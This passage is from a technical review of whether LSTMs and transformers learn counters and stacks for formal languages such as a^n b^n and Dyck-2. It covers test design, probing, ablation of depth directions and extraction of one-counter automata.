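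The most informative comparison is between Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2, because Suzgun and colleagues describe drawing the strings for both from the same Dyck-2 grammar and changing only the correct answers. LSTMs of equal size therefore read the same kind of string and succeeded when counting was enough. But a Dyck-2 grammar never produces crossed brackets such as `([)]`, so if the strings were generated as described, the Shuffle-2 scores don't measure how the LSTMs handle them.

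The Dyck-2 failure is harder to interpret because the LSTMs did not fit even their training strings, so the problem may be learning or network size as much as generalisation. In the construction by Hewitt and colleagues, four units hold a stack of depth two, but strings of 50 symbols can nest 25 deep. A network might store its stack more compactly, but the experiment cannot show whether the networks failed because LSTMs do not learn a stack or because four units are too few.

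### Why predicting closing brackets rewards a counter

Other groups had already reached conflicting conclusions about languages with several kinds of bracket. In *Learning the Dyck Language with Attention-based Seq2Seq Models*, Yu, Vu and Kuhn (2019) attribute much of the conflict to differences in the tasks. By their account, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) tested LSTMs on predicting the next valid closing bracket at any point in a string and concluded that the networks had not learned the grammar. Skachkova and colleagues, also in 2018, tested LSTMs on predicting the last closing bracket of a balanced string, found almost perfect accuracy, and concluded that LSTMs model the language well.

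Predicting the last bracket is a poor test for a stack because that bracket always matches the most recent one opened at depth zero. A machine can find the answer by counting the depth and overwriting one stored bracket each time the count rises from zero, without storing any of the brackets nested inside. In `[](([])`, which is missing its last symbol, the stored bracket is the first `(`, so the answer is `)`. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the task with a four-unit LSTM, the size that had failed on Dyck-2, and it reached perfect accuracy.

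Testing the prediction of closing brackets at every position is better but still lenient. In a balanced string of ten pairs, chosen uniformly from all such strings, an average of 5.5 closing brackets come immediately after their partners, so a machine can predict them by remembering the previous symbol. Another 1.5 return the depth to zero, so a machine that tracks depth and stores the outermost open bracket can predict those too. With two kinds of bracket, a machine that does both and guesses the remaining three scores 85 per cent on average without a stack.

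Bernardy (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, exposed this strategy by reporting accuracy position by position. The training strings had ten brackets of five kinds, nested at most five deep. Each test string wrapped such a string in five more pairs, giving depths from 6 to 10. The network had to predict the kind of each closing bracket, for which random guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy. The accuracy of an LSTM with 40 units fell to about 60 per cent around the first closing brackets of the added layers, then recovered to nearly 90 per cent at the end of the string. Quadrupling the number of units did not remove the dip.

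A network that uses a stack whose contents fade over time should do worst on the brackets it has held longest. The LSTM did better on those than on brackets held for an intermediate time, which Bernardy interprets as a counter combined with a memory of the first bracket. The GRU's accuracy declined steadily with distance and ended close to chance. A network with a built-in stack made no errors.

Yu and colleagues proposed a stricter task, in which the network reads an unfinished string and must write every closing bracket needed to complete it. A prefix with d open brackets has 2^d possible answers of the right length, so a machine that tracks only the depth has about one chance in a thousand of guessing correctly at d = 10. They trained several networks on prefixes of up to 100 symbols. When scoring the first closing bracket, they excluded the easy cases where the prefix ended in an opening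 bracket.

At depths like those in training, an LSTM that generated the completion got the first bracket right in 96.3 per cent of cases and the whole sequence right in 82.1 per cent. Adding attention, which gave the network access to individual input symbols, raised these figures to 99.9 and 97.8 per cent. On deeper strings, the network with attention kept nearly the same first-bracket accuracy up to about three times the training depth, but fully correct completions quickly became rare. In one example, a network trained to depth 10 received a prefix of depth 20, closed the first nine brackets correctly, then jumped to the beginning of the prefix and stopped too early.

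By this stricter measure, Sennhauser and Berwick's negative conclusion holds for strings deeper than those in training. It doesn't settle what an ordinary LSTM can learn within a fixed depth. The encoders used by Yu and colleagues also differ from a standard recogniser because they read the prefix in both directions.

### Long strings and deep strings

Longer random strings also tend to be deeper, so a drop in accuracy on longer strings could be due to length or depth. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) separated the two in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*. They trained LSTMs and transformers on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, once with no limit on depth and once with at most ten brackets open at a time, and tested each network under the same depth rule used in its training. Scores are again percentages of strings with every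 prediction right, averaged over the five best settings of each network.

| Test strings | Dyck-2, LSTM | Dyck-2, transformer | Dyck-3, LSTM | Dyck-3, transformer | Dyck-4, LSTM | Dyck-4, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any depth, 2–50 symbols | 99.5 | 95.1 | 97.3 | 87.7 | 97.8 | 92.7 |
| Any depth, 52–100 symbols | 75.1 | 21.8 | 54.0 | 26.2 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| Depth ≤ 10, 2–50 symbols | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 90.1 | 99.9 | 94.4 |
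| Depth ≤ 10, 52–100 symbols | 99.6 | 92.1 | 96.3 | 48.9 | 95.1 | 49.3 |
| Depth ≤ 10, 102–150 symbols | 96.0 | 36.3 | 89.5 | 6.4 | 87.0 | 5.6 |

Depth was the main obstacle for the LSTMs. With depth limited, they handled Dyck-2 strings up to three times as long as any in training, with little loss of accuracy. The transformers still lost accuracy as strings got longer, which Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest may be because training never covered the position codes for those lengths. In a separate experiment, they trained both architectures on depths up to 15 and tested them on greater depths at the same lengths. Accuracy fell gradually for both, but less for the transformers.

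The 99.5 per cent for unrestricted Dyck-2 contradicts the 31 per cent median in the earlier experiment. Bhattamishra and colleagues attribute the difference to their wider search over training settings, which covered about 56 settings per data set for the LSTMs, with 4 to 256 hidden units. They say the result also held within the earlier size limits, for example with eight units. But eight units is still twice the size of the LSTM that failed, and an average over the best five settings is a more favourable measure than a median over ten runs of a single setting. The later result shows that LSTMs can learn Dyck-2 at the training lengths, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

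In one exhaustive check, they had a trained LSTM generate every string it allowed up to length 10, and it produced exactly the 1,619 strings of Dyck-2 in that range. This rules out both a separate counter for each kind of bracket and the outermost-bracket shortcut at those lengths, since either would have generated wrong strings. The check can't distinguish a pushdown automaton with a depth limit from an equivalent finite automaton.

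### How close the wrong strings lie

In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) returned to accept-or-reject training and varied the strings that the network should reject. They trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with ten random starts per condition. They compared the LSTMs with second-order networks, in which each entry of the new state depends on products of input and state entries. They also froze some networks at their random initial weights and trained only the final classifier, to measure how much it could achieve without a learned counter.

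The wrong strings came from three sources: random sampling, edits to correct strings that changed at most a quarter of their length, and near misses that kept the structure but broke the count, such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n. Mean accuracy on a^n b^n c^n fell as they came closer:

| Wrong strings | LSTM | LSTM, only classifier trained | Second-order network | Second-order, only classifier trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
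| Random | 99.28 | 93.14 | 99.27 | 83.32 |
| Edited | 90.17 | 78.60 | 97.27 | 69.66 |
| Near misses | 74.35 | 74.48 | 82.10 | 69.85 |

When the wrong strings were random, an LSTM with frozen recurrent weights and a trained classifier scored 93 per cent, so a score in the nineties on such a test is almost no evidence of counting. When the wrong strings were near misses, training the whole LSTM did not improve the average score over training the classifier alone, though the best of the ten fully trained LSTMs reached 87.49 per cent and the best frozen one 75.64 per cent.

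Edited strings can make languages that need a stack look easier than one that needs only a counter. The second-order networks scored 80.57 per cent on Dyck-1 (the counter language), but 82.57 on Dyck-2, 94.55 on Dyck-4 and 98.40 on Dyck-6. The networks for more kinds of bracket were larger, which may account for part of this. When there are many kinds, a random edit is also more likely to leave a clash such as `(]`, which a network can detect from neighbouring symbols.

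Dave and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks operate mainly as state machines, settling into a limited number of stable states, and that a capable classifier hides the collapse of their counters. They argue in part that tanh flattens large counts before they reach the classifier. Flattening alone does not prevent a network from recognizing a^n b^n, because an accurate counter ends at zero. But a counter can drift. If each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, the counter ends at 1 after 100 of each, as if one b were missing.

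The experiments support only the conclusion that LSTMs trained with one label per string often fail to learn an exact count, and that lenient tests hide this failure. They do not overturn the Dyck-1 result, where the LSTM received feedback on every prefix and had to find every return to zero to be scored correct. An error on a near miss also doesn't show that the network learned a finite automaton, since a badly calibrated counter makes the same error.

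### Tests from 2026

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, avoided training transformers to accept or reject strings from Dyck languages because they thought it was hard to design wrong strings that rule out shortcuts. Instead, they trained four-layer transformers to predict the set of symbols that could come next at each position, and called a size solved if at least one run got 90 per cent of strings entirely right. With at most four brackets open at once, the transformers solved Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every size up to 256 pairs when training and test sizes matched. Without a depth limit, they solved both only up to 64 pairs.

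Next they trained on 8 to 32 pairs and tested on up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and position encoding with five runs each. No combination worked up to 256 pairs on either depth-limited language or on unlimited Dyck-2. On unlimited Dyck-1, one run succeeded, using a medium-sized transformer without position encoding. The success is consistent with a counter built by averaging, but at one run in 135, training did not produce it reliably.

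The transformers' failure on depth-limited strings is more informative, because at most four brackets are open at once and only the length changes. Without a limit, longer strings also tend to be deeper. The maximum depth of a random balanced string of n pairs averages about √(πn) − 3/2, or roughly 9 for 32 pairs and 27 for 256. LSTMs passed a depth-limited test of this kind in 2020.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027; preprint November 2026) tests 256-unit LSTMs and five-layer transformers on fifteen tasks that transform one string into another. One task applies a series of pushes and pops to a stack and reads out the result, and another reverses a string. He and Wu trained the networks on lengths up to 40, tested them on lengths 41 to 500, and counted a task as solved if the average score reached 99 per cent.

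Neither the LSTMs nor the transformers solved stack manipulation or reversal, but a network with a separate memory solved both. Of the 19 LSTM runs that fitted their training lengths, 12 also succeeded at the longer lengths, all on tasks that a finite automaton can do. None of the 19 transformer runs that fitted their training lengths succeeded at the longer ones. One transformer reversed 40 symbols perfectly but was at chance by length 50.

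These tasks demand more than recognising Dyck-2 with a depth limit, because reversing 500 symbols requires storing all 500. An LSTM could therefore fail them and still keep a small stack reliably. He and Wu also prove that if a controller with k states follows a correct procedure, another with (m + 2)k states can behave identically on all inputs up to size m and fail at size m + 1. The extra states count the input and stop at m + 1, so any test of this kind has to go further beyond the training lengths when the network is larger.

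### A test set for a^n b^n

If the network was trained on n from 1 to 50, the strings below should run to about n = 1,000. Results should be kept separate for each n, because an average doesn't show where the errors begin.

| Strings | Failure | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n, n ≤ 50 | Rejects some | The network has not learned the training language |
| a^n b^n, n > 50 | Rejects all beyond some n | A counter with a limited range, or a finite automaton |
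| a^n b^n, n > 50 | Errors appear gradually as n grows | Drift |
| a^n b^(n+1) and a^(n+1) b^n | Accepts at large n only | Neighbouring counts have become indistinguishable, or drift |
| a^n b^(n+1) and a^(n+1) b^n | Accepts only one of the two types | The network checks "at least as many" instead of "equally many" |
| a^(n−1) b^(n+1) | Accepts, although it rejects a^n b^(n+1) | The network checks that the length is even |
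| a^n b^(3n) | Accepts | The network checks only that a's precede b's |
| `aababb`, `abab` | Accepts, but rejects `baba` | A counter for Dyck-1, with no check on order |
| `baba`, b^n a^n | Accepts | A comparison of totals, with no check on order |

For a network that predicts next symbols, a single curve replaces several of these rows. The tester feeds the network n a's, then b's one at a time, and plots the number of b's at which it first predicts the end against n. An exact counter gives a straight line with slope 1. A counter with a limited range gives a line that flattens, and a counter whose steps up and down differ in size usually gives a line with the wrong slope.

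### A test set for Dyck-2

The training strings might have up to 50 symbols and at most ten open brackets. Random sampling rarely produces the useful cases, so most of them must be written by hand or generated by a short program.

| Strings | Failure | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 500 symbols, at most ten open | Errors increase with length | The memory decays, or depends on position |
| Fifteen random opening brackets and their partners | Errors begin beyond a fixed depth | A stack with a depth limit, or a finite automaton |
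| `([)]`, alone or inside longer strings | Accepts | One counter for each kind of bracket |
| `([[]))`, with only the middle pair mismatched | Accepts | Overall depth plus the outermost and most recent brackets |
| `)(` and `][` | Accepts | A comparison of totals that ignores order |
| A prefix of depth d, to complete in full | Only the first few closing brackets are right | The network keeps only the top of the stack |
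| A prefix of depth d, to complete in full | The first and last are right, the middle ones wrong | A counter with a memory of the outermost bracket |
| `([` and `([(())[]`, compared | Different predictions for the next symbol | Brackets that have already closed still affect the state |

The last row adapts a check by Yu and colleagues, who compared the network's internal states before and after a balanced block. It compares predictions instead, which requires no access to those states. The depth test should use many random sequences of opening brackets, because a finite automaton that can track all 2,047 stacks up to depth 10 would need over two million states to do the same up to depth 20.

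## Finding the counter inside the network

Behavioural tests can show that a network distinguishes 1,000 a's from 1,001, but not where in its state it stores the count. Extraction often depends on knowing this, because a learning algorithm can use the counter's value only after someone has identified the number, or combination of numbers, that holds it.

The search has four steps:

1. Run the network on strings in which the count and the position come apart. While a network reads the a's of a^n b^n, a counter and a clock rise together, so the b's matter more. Random Dyck-1 strings are better still, if the network can handle them.
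2. Plot every entry of the state after each symbol. On a^n b^n, a counter draws a triangle, with a straight line up during the a's and a straight line down during the b's.
3. Fit each candidate entry c_t to the running count k_t with a line, c_t ≈ α·k_t + β. The slope α is the size of one step, and the scatter around the line shows how even the steps are. If no single entry fits, a weighted sum of several may.
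4. Change the entry by α partway through a string and let the network continue. If the entry is the counter, raising it by one step after `aaaaa` should make the network reject `aaaaabbbbb` and accept the same string with a sixth b. Changes of the same size to other entries should not have this effect.

An entry can pass the first three steps and fail the fourth, because a network may record a quantity that does not affect its decision.

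### Counting by winding and unwinding

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, found no counter in their plots, though they had expected to see one. They trained 20 simple recurrent networks, each with two hidden units, to predict the next symbol of a^n b^n for n up to 11. After two million training symbols, the best network was right up to n = 18. The activations of both its hidden units swung back and forth, whereas a counter's activation would have moved steadily in one direction with each a.

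The size of the swings in activation encoded the count. With each a, one unit's activation moved closer to a resting value, landing on alternate sides of it. At the first b, the other unit took over, and its swings grew until one crossed the threshold at which the network predicts a new string. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. They extended the range to n = 85 by adjusting the recurrent weights by hand. This is better evidence for their account than the plot alone, because they altered the supposed mechanism and the behaviour improved. However, further training did not preserve the solution, and after another million symbols none of the 20 networks was right beyond n = 11.

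Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, illustrate the arithmetic with a single number x that starts at 0 and does not oscillate:

```
a:       x → x/2 + 1/2
b:       x → 2x − 1
aaabbb:  0 → 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.875 → 0.75 → 0.5 → 0
```

The value 1 is a fixed point for both symbols. Each a halves the distance from x to 1 and each b doubles it, so equal numbers of a's and b's bring x back to 0. After n a's, the distance is 2^(−n). The logarithm of the distance is exactly linear in n, but a straight line would fit x itself poorly, so someone who tried only straight-line fits of x to the count could miss an exact counter.

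Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, used the theory of dynamical systems to explain how a trained network does this. Near a fixed point, reading the same symbol again multiplies the state's displacement in certain directions by a constant, called an eigenvalue. A size below 1 draws the state in, a size above 1 pushes it away, and a negative sign makes it jump from side to side. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, summarise the two conditions that the 1999 analysis identified:

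- The largest eigenvalues for a and b must be reciprocals in size, so that each b undoes the contraction of one a.
- The fixed point for a must lie on the line along which b draws the state towards its own fixed point. The first b then moves the state close to that point and preserves the small displacement that encodes the count.

Bodén and Blair tested these conditions on second-order networks with two state units, trained on strings with n up to 10. About 150 of 1,200 networks learned the training strings, and roughly 80 per cent of those counted by oscillating. In a sample of 60 such networks, the eigenvalues averaged −0.68 for a and −1.42 for b, with an average product of 0.96, so both conditions approximately held. If the dynamics were exactly linear, a network with these average rates would fall about a tenth of a step behind with each a. A well-placed threshold could absorb the accumulated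 error up to about n = 10.

Another 15 per cent of the successful networks used a spiral, in which the state wound in towards a fixed point during the a's and unwound in the opposite direction during the b's. In a few, the state moved steadily one way and then back. These would look most like a counter on a plot, but they generalised poorly.

The count is harder to see in networks trained on harder languages. Rodriguez and Wiles trained networks with five hidden units on a^n b^m B^m A^n, where the network must remember the number of a's while it counts the b's and B's. In their best network, no unit held the number of a's during that time, so plotting one unit at a time would not have revealed it. The network kept the number only as a small displacement in the state it reached after the last B. It made 28 errors on the 68 different training strings, but it correctly processed a^9 b^9 B^9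 A^9, which has 36 letters, while the longest training strings had 24. Rodriguez and Wiles conclude that the network used interdependent counters rather than a stack.

### Counters in LSTM cells

In 2001 Gers and Schmidhuber found counters in LSTMs that were much easier to recognise. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, they describe their LSTMs as, to their knowledge, the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language, a^n b^n c^n. According to *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018), Gers and Schmidhuber's 2001 journal paper found that one hidden unit was enough for a^n b^n and two for a^n b^n c^n, and its analysis of the cell states and gates showed that the networks counted up and down at particular places in the string.

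In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe the usual solution for a^n b^n c^n in more detail. Their networks had two cells. One typically rose on each a and fell on each b, and a c emptied it. The other did the same for b's and c's, much as in the two-counter machine for this language.

The cells counted up in slightly smaller steps than they counted down, which lets a simple threshold detect the last b. Suppose each a adds u and each b subtracts a slightly larger amount d. After n a's and m b's, the cell holds nu − md. It first falls below zero at the nth b, the last one, if n is at most d/(d − u). With u = 0.999 and d = 1, this holds up to n = 1,000.

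With ordinary gradient descent and training on n up to 10, the networks were correct up to n = 28 on average and 52 at best. Training on n up to 40 was enough for every length tested, up to 500. Gers and colleagues also trained networks with a Kalman filter, which uses all earlier data when updating the weights. One of these networks, trained on n up to 10, was correct up to n = 10,000. If it counted in the way just described, its upward and downward steps differed by no more than about one part in 10,000.

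Individual cells don't always act as separate counters. cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, a small code project that repeats the 2001 experiments, trained an LSTM with two cells on a^n b^n. One cell counted up and down linearly, and the other was its complement. With three cells on a^n b^n c^n, each block of letters drove a different combination of cells, and no clean pair of counters stood out. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber found that LSTMs with 36 units were more stable than those with the minimum number, though they did not necessarily generalise further. They conjecture that the units in larger networks count collaboratively. If so, a weighted sum of cells could track the count well even if no single cell does.

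### LSTMs and GRUs compared

Weiss and colleagues used plots and also recorded exactly where each network failed. They trained one-layer, ten-dimensional LSTMs and GRUs to accept or reject strings, with n up to 100 for a^n b^n and up to 50 for a^n b^n c^n. For the strings to be rejected, they drew each block's length independently and made sure the lengths were not all equal. Training continued until the networks made no errors on a held-out set of such strings.

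| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n, trained to n = 100 | Correct to n = 256, then rejects a^n b^n and accepts a^n b^(n+1) for a while | Accepts a^n b^(n+1) above n = 38 and a^n b^(n+2) above n = 97; rejects a^n b^n above n = 198 |
| a^n b^n c^n, trained to n = 50 | Correct to n = 100, then also accepts a^n b^(n+1) c^n; rejects a^n b^n c^n above n = 120 | Accepts a^9 b^10 c^12; rejects a^n b^n c^n above n = 63 |

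The GRU therefore made mistakes well inside its training range, despite its perfect score on the held-out set. This is partly because training rarely penalised it for confusing neighbouring counts. When two lengths between 1 and 100 are chosen independently, only about one wrong string in a hundred has exactly one b too many.

For each language, Weiss and colleagues also scored the networks on 1,000 strings whose block lengths differed slightly. They drew n from 0 to 200 for a^n b^n and from 0 to 150 for a^n b^n c^n, then changed each block's length by a random amount between −2 and 2.

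| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 100% | 87.0% |
| a^n b^n c^n | 98.6% | 86.9% |

A machine that rejects everything provides a baseline for these scores. If the changes are whole numbers and all five are equally likely, it would score about 80 per cent on a^n b^n and 96 per cent on a^n b^n c^n. The GRU's 86.9 per cent on a^n b^n c^n would then be worse than rejecting everything, and the LSTM's 98.6 per cent would be less impressive than it looks. The failure points in the first table are more informative than the averages.

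Weiss and colleagues ran the a^n b^n networks on 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's and plotted all ten state dimensions. The LSTM misclassifies this string, but its cell state still clearly counts. In the LSTM trained on a^n b^n c^n, the plot for a^100 b^100 c^100 shows two dimensions acting as counters, with slightly uneven steps. Some dimensions of the GRU trained on a^n b^n may count over a limited range, but they become erratic around the 1,750th symbol, and the network makes errors on much shorter strings. The plots for the GRU trained on a^n b^n c^n are even harder to interpret.

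A plot like this shows that one coordinate of the state follows the count on the plotted strings, but not that the classifier uses that coordinate. For the LSTM, the pattern of errors is some evidence that it does. Beyond n = 256, the network consistently predicted one b too many, as it would if it relied on a counter that ended about half a step too high. A mismatch of 0.002 between the up and down steps would add up to that much by n = 256.

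Weiss and colleagues did not report editing the cells, which would be a more direct test and is easy to do in an LSTM. An experimenter could run the network on seven a's, copy the counting cell's value, and paste it into a second run that has read only five. If the cell is the counter, the second run should accept after seven b's and reject after five. If it still accepts after five, the network must be using a count stored somewhere else. Copying the value from another run also avoids setting the cell to a level it never normally reaches.

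### Probing transformers for stack depth

A transformer's vectors mix many quantities, so plots of single entries are less useful. Researchers usually look for a count with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property from the network's internal vectors while keeping the network's weights fixed. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the entries, serves the same purpose as the fit in step 3.

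Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, probed transformers trained on Dyck-1 and on shuffles of two, four and six Dyck-1 languages. Each transformer had one layer with four attention heads and learned to predict which symbols could come next in strings of 2 to 50 symbols. For each kind of bracket, a separate probe took the transformer's vector after a symbol and predicted how many brackets of that kind were open. Tiwari and colleagues call this counter value a stack depth.

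Even the linear probes were accurate. To check that the probes were not just memorising, Tiwari and colleagues trained control probes on the same vectors with randomised depths, and these scored near chance. The gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity, was 48.8 percentage points for linear probes on Dyck-1, 68.7 on Shuffle-2, 83.6 on Shuffle-4 and 85.8 on Shuffle-6, for one stack of each language.

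Oddly, selectivity rises with the number of counters. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that each stack in a larger shuffle changes less often, about once every six symbols in Shuffle-6. The depths are probably also easier to guess. Strings of at most 50 symbols contain few brackets of each of the six kinds, so most depths will be small. A selectivity of 85.8 points means the control probe scored at most 14.2 per cent, and always answering with the most common depth would probably score higher. Part of the selectivity may therefore reflect easy guesses.

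Tiwari and colleagues also tested the method on a transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance. They used a compiler called Tracr to turn a short program for Dyck-1 into transformer weights, and the probes found the depth there too. This shows that the method can detect depth when it is present, but it doesn't rule out false positives. The natural check for those would be to test the probes on a transformer with random weights. Attention averages over earlier symbols even before training, so some information about the number of open brackets may reach the final vector without the network having learned to count.

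A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information in a form simple enough for that probe to decode. Tiwari and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the network uses it. These languages give particular reason to doubt that it does, because the correct prediction depends only on whether each depth is zero. A probe can distinguish depth 3 from depth 4 perfectly even when the difference has no effect on the prediction at that position.

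### A decodable count that the output ignores

This gap appears in language models. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14, and the two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

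Venkatesh then trained a linear probe at each layer on prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the correct number at every layer after the embedding, including the layer where the model settles on 8. Venkatesh decoded the model's provisional answer at different points within that layer and traced the error to a feed-forward block. The leading number was 12 before the block and 8 after it. Setting the block's output to zero changed the model's answer, so the block contributes to the error. The model makes this error even though the correct number can be decoded from the same layer.

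The probe may have read token position rather than a count of apples. Each word takes one token and the rest of the prompt is constant, so the number of apples determines the length of the prompt. A probe could therefore recover the right number from a vector that encodes only its position. Plots of the a's in a^n b^n have the same problem, because the count of a's rises with position. Lists that mix apples with varying numbers of other words would separate count from position. Either way, a probe can recover the correct answer from a model that gets the question wrong.

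### Removing the depth direction

In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, published in June 2026, Nishit Singh tested whether networks like those of Tiwari and colleagues use the depth that the probes find. The transformers had the same small design, and those for the shuffles made no errors on validation strings. Singh trained a linear probe for each stack and extracted from its weights the single direction w along which the probe's scores vary most. He then removed that direction from the transformer's final vector h:

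```
h' = h − α (w · h) w
```

Here w has length 1, w · h measures how far h extends along w, and α sets how much of that component to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), full removal leaves (0, 4). The edited vector went straight to the decoder, the linear layer that turns it into predictions.

On Shuffle-6, removing the direction w for any one of the six stacks reduced the share of strings on which the network got every prediction right to nearly zero. Accuracy per position, a more lenient measure, fell much less. Removing random directions had no effect.

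Singh concludes that the stack representation is causally necessary for the model's performance. The experiment supports a narrower claim. The decoder gives each symbol s a score v_s · h + b_s, where v_s is a vector of weights and b_s a constant, and predicts the symbol if the score is high enough. The edit changes that score by exactly

```
−α (w · h)(w · v_s)
```

The damage therefore depends on how much the probe's direction overlaps with the decoder's weights and on the size of the component removed from h. The result shows that the overlap matters, so the decoder uses some of the information the probe detects, which the probes alone had not established. But a direction that only separates zero from every other depth would produce the same collapse as one that encodes the full count.

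Random directions are also a weak comparison, because in 64 dimensions a random direction accounts on average for 1/64 of a vector's squared length, while w may account for far more. A fairer control would remove an equally large component unrelated to depth. It would also help to replace the component along w with its average value instead of zero, because the decoder's constants may depend on that average.

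Singh edited only the final vector and did not rerun the transformer, and he proposes edits in the middle of the network as the next step. A graded edit would reveal more than complete removal. Suppose that, by the probe's line of best fit, each open bracket corresponds to a shift of α along some direction. If the network stores a count there, a shift of −α should remove the closing bracket from the predictions at depth 1, but at depth 3 this should take a shift of −3α. If the network stores only whether the depth is zero, the same shift should work at every depth. In a one-layer transformer, either edit affects only the prediction at that position, because later positions compute their own averages from the input symbols. An edit to an LSTM's counting cell carries forward through the rest of the string, so it better tests whether the network updates a counter as well as reading one.

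## Building a counter automaton from queries and counter readings

A cell that rises on each `a` and falls on each `b` ends at zero on `aabb`, but also on `abab` and `baba`, so something else in the network must distinguish these strings. An extracted automaton therefore needs states and transitions as well as a counter, and a learner has to find them by querying the network on well-chosen strings.

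### A one-counter automaton for a^n b^n

Each step of a deterministic one-counter automaton depends on its current state, the input symbol and whether the counter is zero. In Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith's definition, the automaton accepts if it finishes in an accepting state, whatever the counter's value.

This rule for acceptance changes how the automaton has to count. The three-state machine for a^n b^n described earlier counts every a and accepts only if it finishes with the counter at zero. An automaton that accepts by state alone can't make that final check, because it tests the counter only when it reads a symbol. The counter must therefore be at zero already when the last b arrives. If every a counted, the counter would stand at 1 before the last b and at 2 before the second-last, and a zero test can't distinguish 1 from 2. The simplest remedy is to leave the first a uncounted:

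| State | On a | On b, counter at zero | On b, counter above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to A | Go to Reject | Never happens |
| A | Stay, add 1 | Go to Accept | Go to B, subtract 1 |
| B | Go to Reject | Go to Accept | Stay, subtract 1 |
| Accept | Go to Reject | Go to Reject | Never happens |
| Reject | Stay | Stay | Stay |

On `aaabbb` it runs as follows:

```
(Start, 0) –a→ (A, 0) –a→ (A, 1) –a→ (A, 2) –b→ (B, 1) –b→ (B, 0) –b→ (Accept, 0)
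```

Dyck-1 works the same way, with an accepting state for depth zero and a counter that holds the depth minus one. An automaton for a^n b^n a, however, can count every a, because the extra symbol at the end lets it test the counter once more.

### From a cell's value to a counter reading

Several learning algorithms also ask counter-value queries: what is the counter's value after a given string? Once someone has found the counting cell and fitted its value c to a line with slope α and intercept β, the network's count is (c − β)/α, rounded to the nearest whole number k. To match the automaton above, the reading must then shift down by one without going below zero:

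```
symbol               a  a  a  b  b  b
network's count k    1  2  3  2  1  0
automaton's counter  0  1  2  1  0  0
```

Rounding gives the right answer as long as the accumulated drift stays below half a step. If a network counts by halving its distance from a fixed point, the logarithm of that distance replaces c.

Strings that can no longer be accepted cause a less obvious problem. After m b's at the start of a string, the cell's value may be −m. The shifted reading is zero for every m, yet it takes m + 2 a's to raise the reading to 1. No one-counter automaton can do this, because it would have to store m while its counter is zero. Whoever supplies the readings should therefore freeze them once no continuation could lead to acceptance.

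### Waiting for a pattern to repeat

The older algorithms start from finite automata. Each combination of a state and a counter value behaves like one state of an infinite automaton, and L\* can learn the beginning of that automaton. For a^n b^n, it has two states, A_v and B_v, for each counter value v, and above zero the transitions look the same at every value:

```
A_v –a→ A_(v+1)      A_v –b→ B_(v−1)      B_v –b→ B_(v−1)
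```

A learner that notices the repetition can replace all these states with A, B and a counter.

Work on the problem goes back at least to Berman and Roos (1987), in *Learning One-Counter Languages in Polynomial Time (Extended Abstract)*. Fahmy and Roos (1995), in *Efficient Learning of Real Time One-Counter Automata*, proposed learning an initial segment of the infinite automaton and then decomposing it into a finite control and a counter. Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet (2021), in *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata*, could not reconstruct that algorithm from its description and found an example on which it did not give the expected result.

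In 2010 Neider and Löding published an algorithm for learning visibly one-counter automata, in which the input symbol alone determines how the counter changes. Their algorithm can use partial equivalence queries, which check whether a finite automaton is correct on the part of the language in which the counter stays within a given bound. Bruyère and colleagues added counter-value queries so that the approach could handle automata whose counter changes also depend on the state.

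All these methods have the weakness that the pattern may take a very long time to repeat. Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith illustrate this with a language they call PrimeMatch. For the primes 2 and 3, it contains the strings a^n p₂ b^(n−1) a with n even and a^n p₃ b^(n−1) a with n divisible by 3, where p₂ and p₃ are single symbols. A one-counter automaton can count the a's, then check divisibility by following a loop of two or three states as it reads the b's. It needs only eight states: one for the a's, five in the two loops, one to accept and one to reject.

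A finite automaton can't postpone the check. By the end of the a's, its state must already determine which of the two symbols could still lead to acceptance:

| Number of a's | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₂ possible | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| p₃ possible | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

The pattern repeats after six counter values, or 12 states. In general, the number of counter values before it repeats is the product of the primes, whereas the size of the one-counter automaton grows only with their sum. For the six primes up to 13, the one-counter automaton needs 44 states, but a learner would have to build more than 60,000 states of the finite automaton before the pattern repeated, even if it had the counter's value after every string.

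### MinOCA: a finite automaton over tagged symbols
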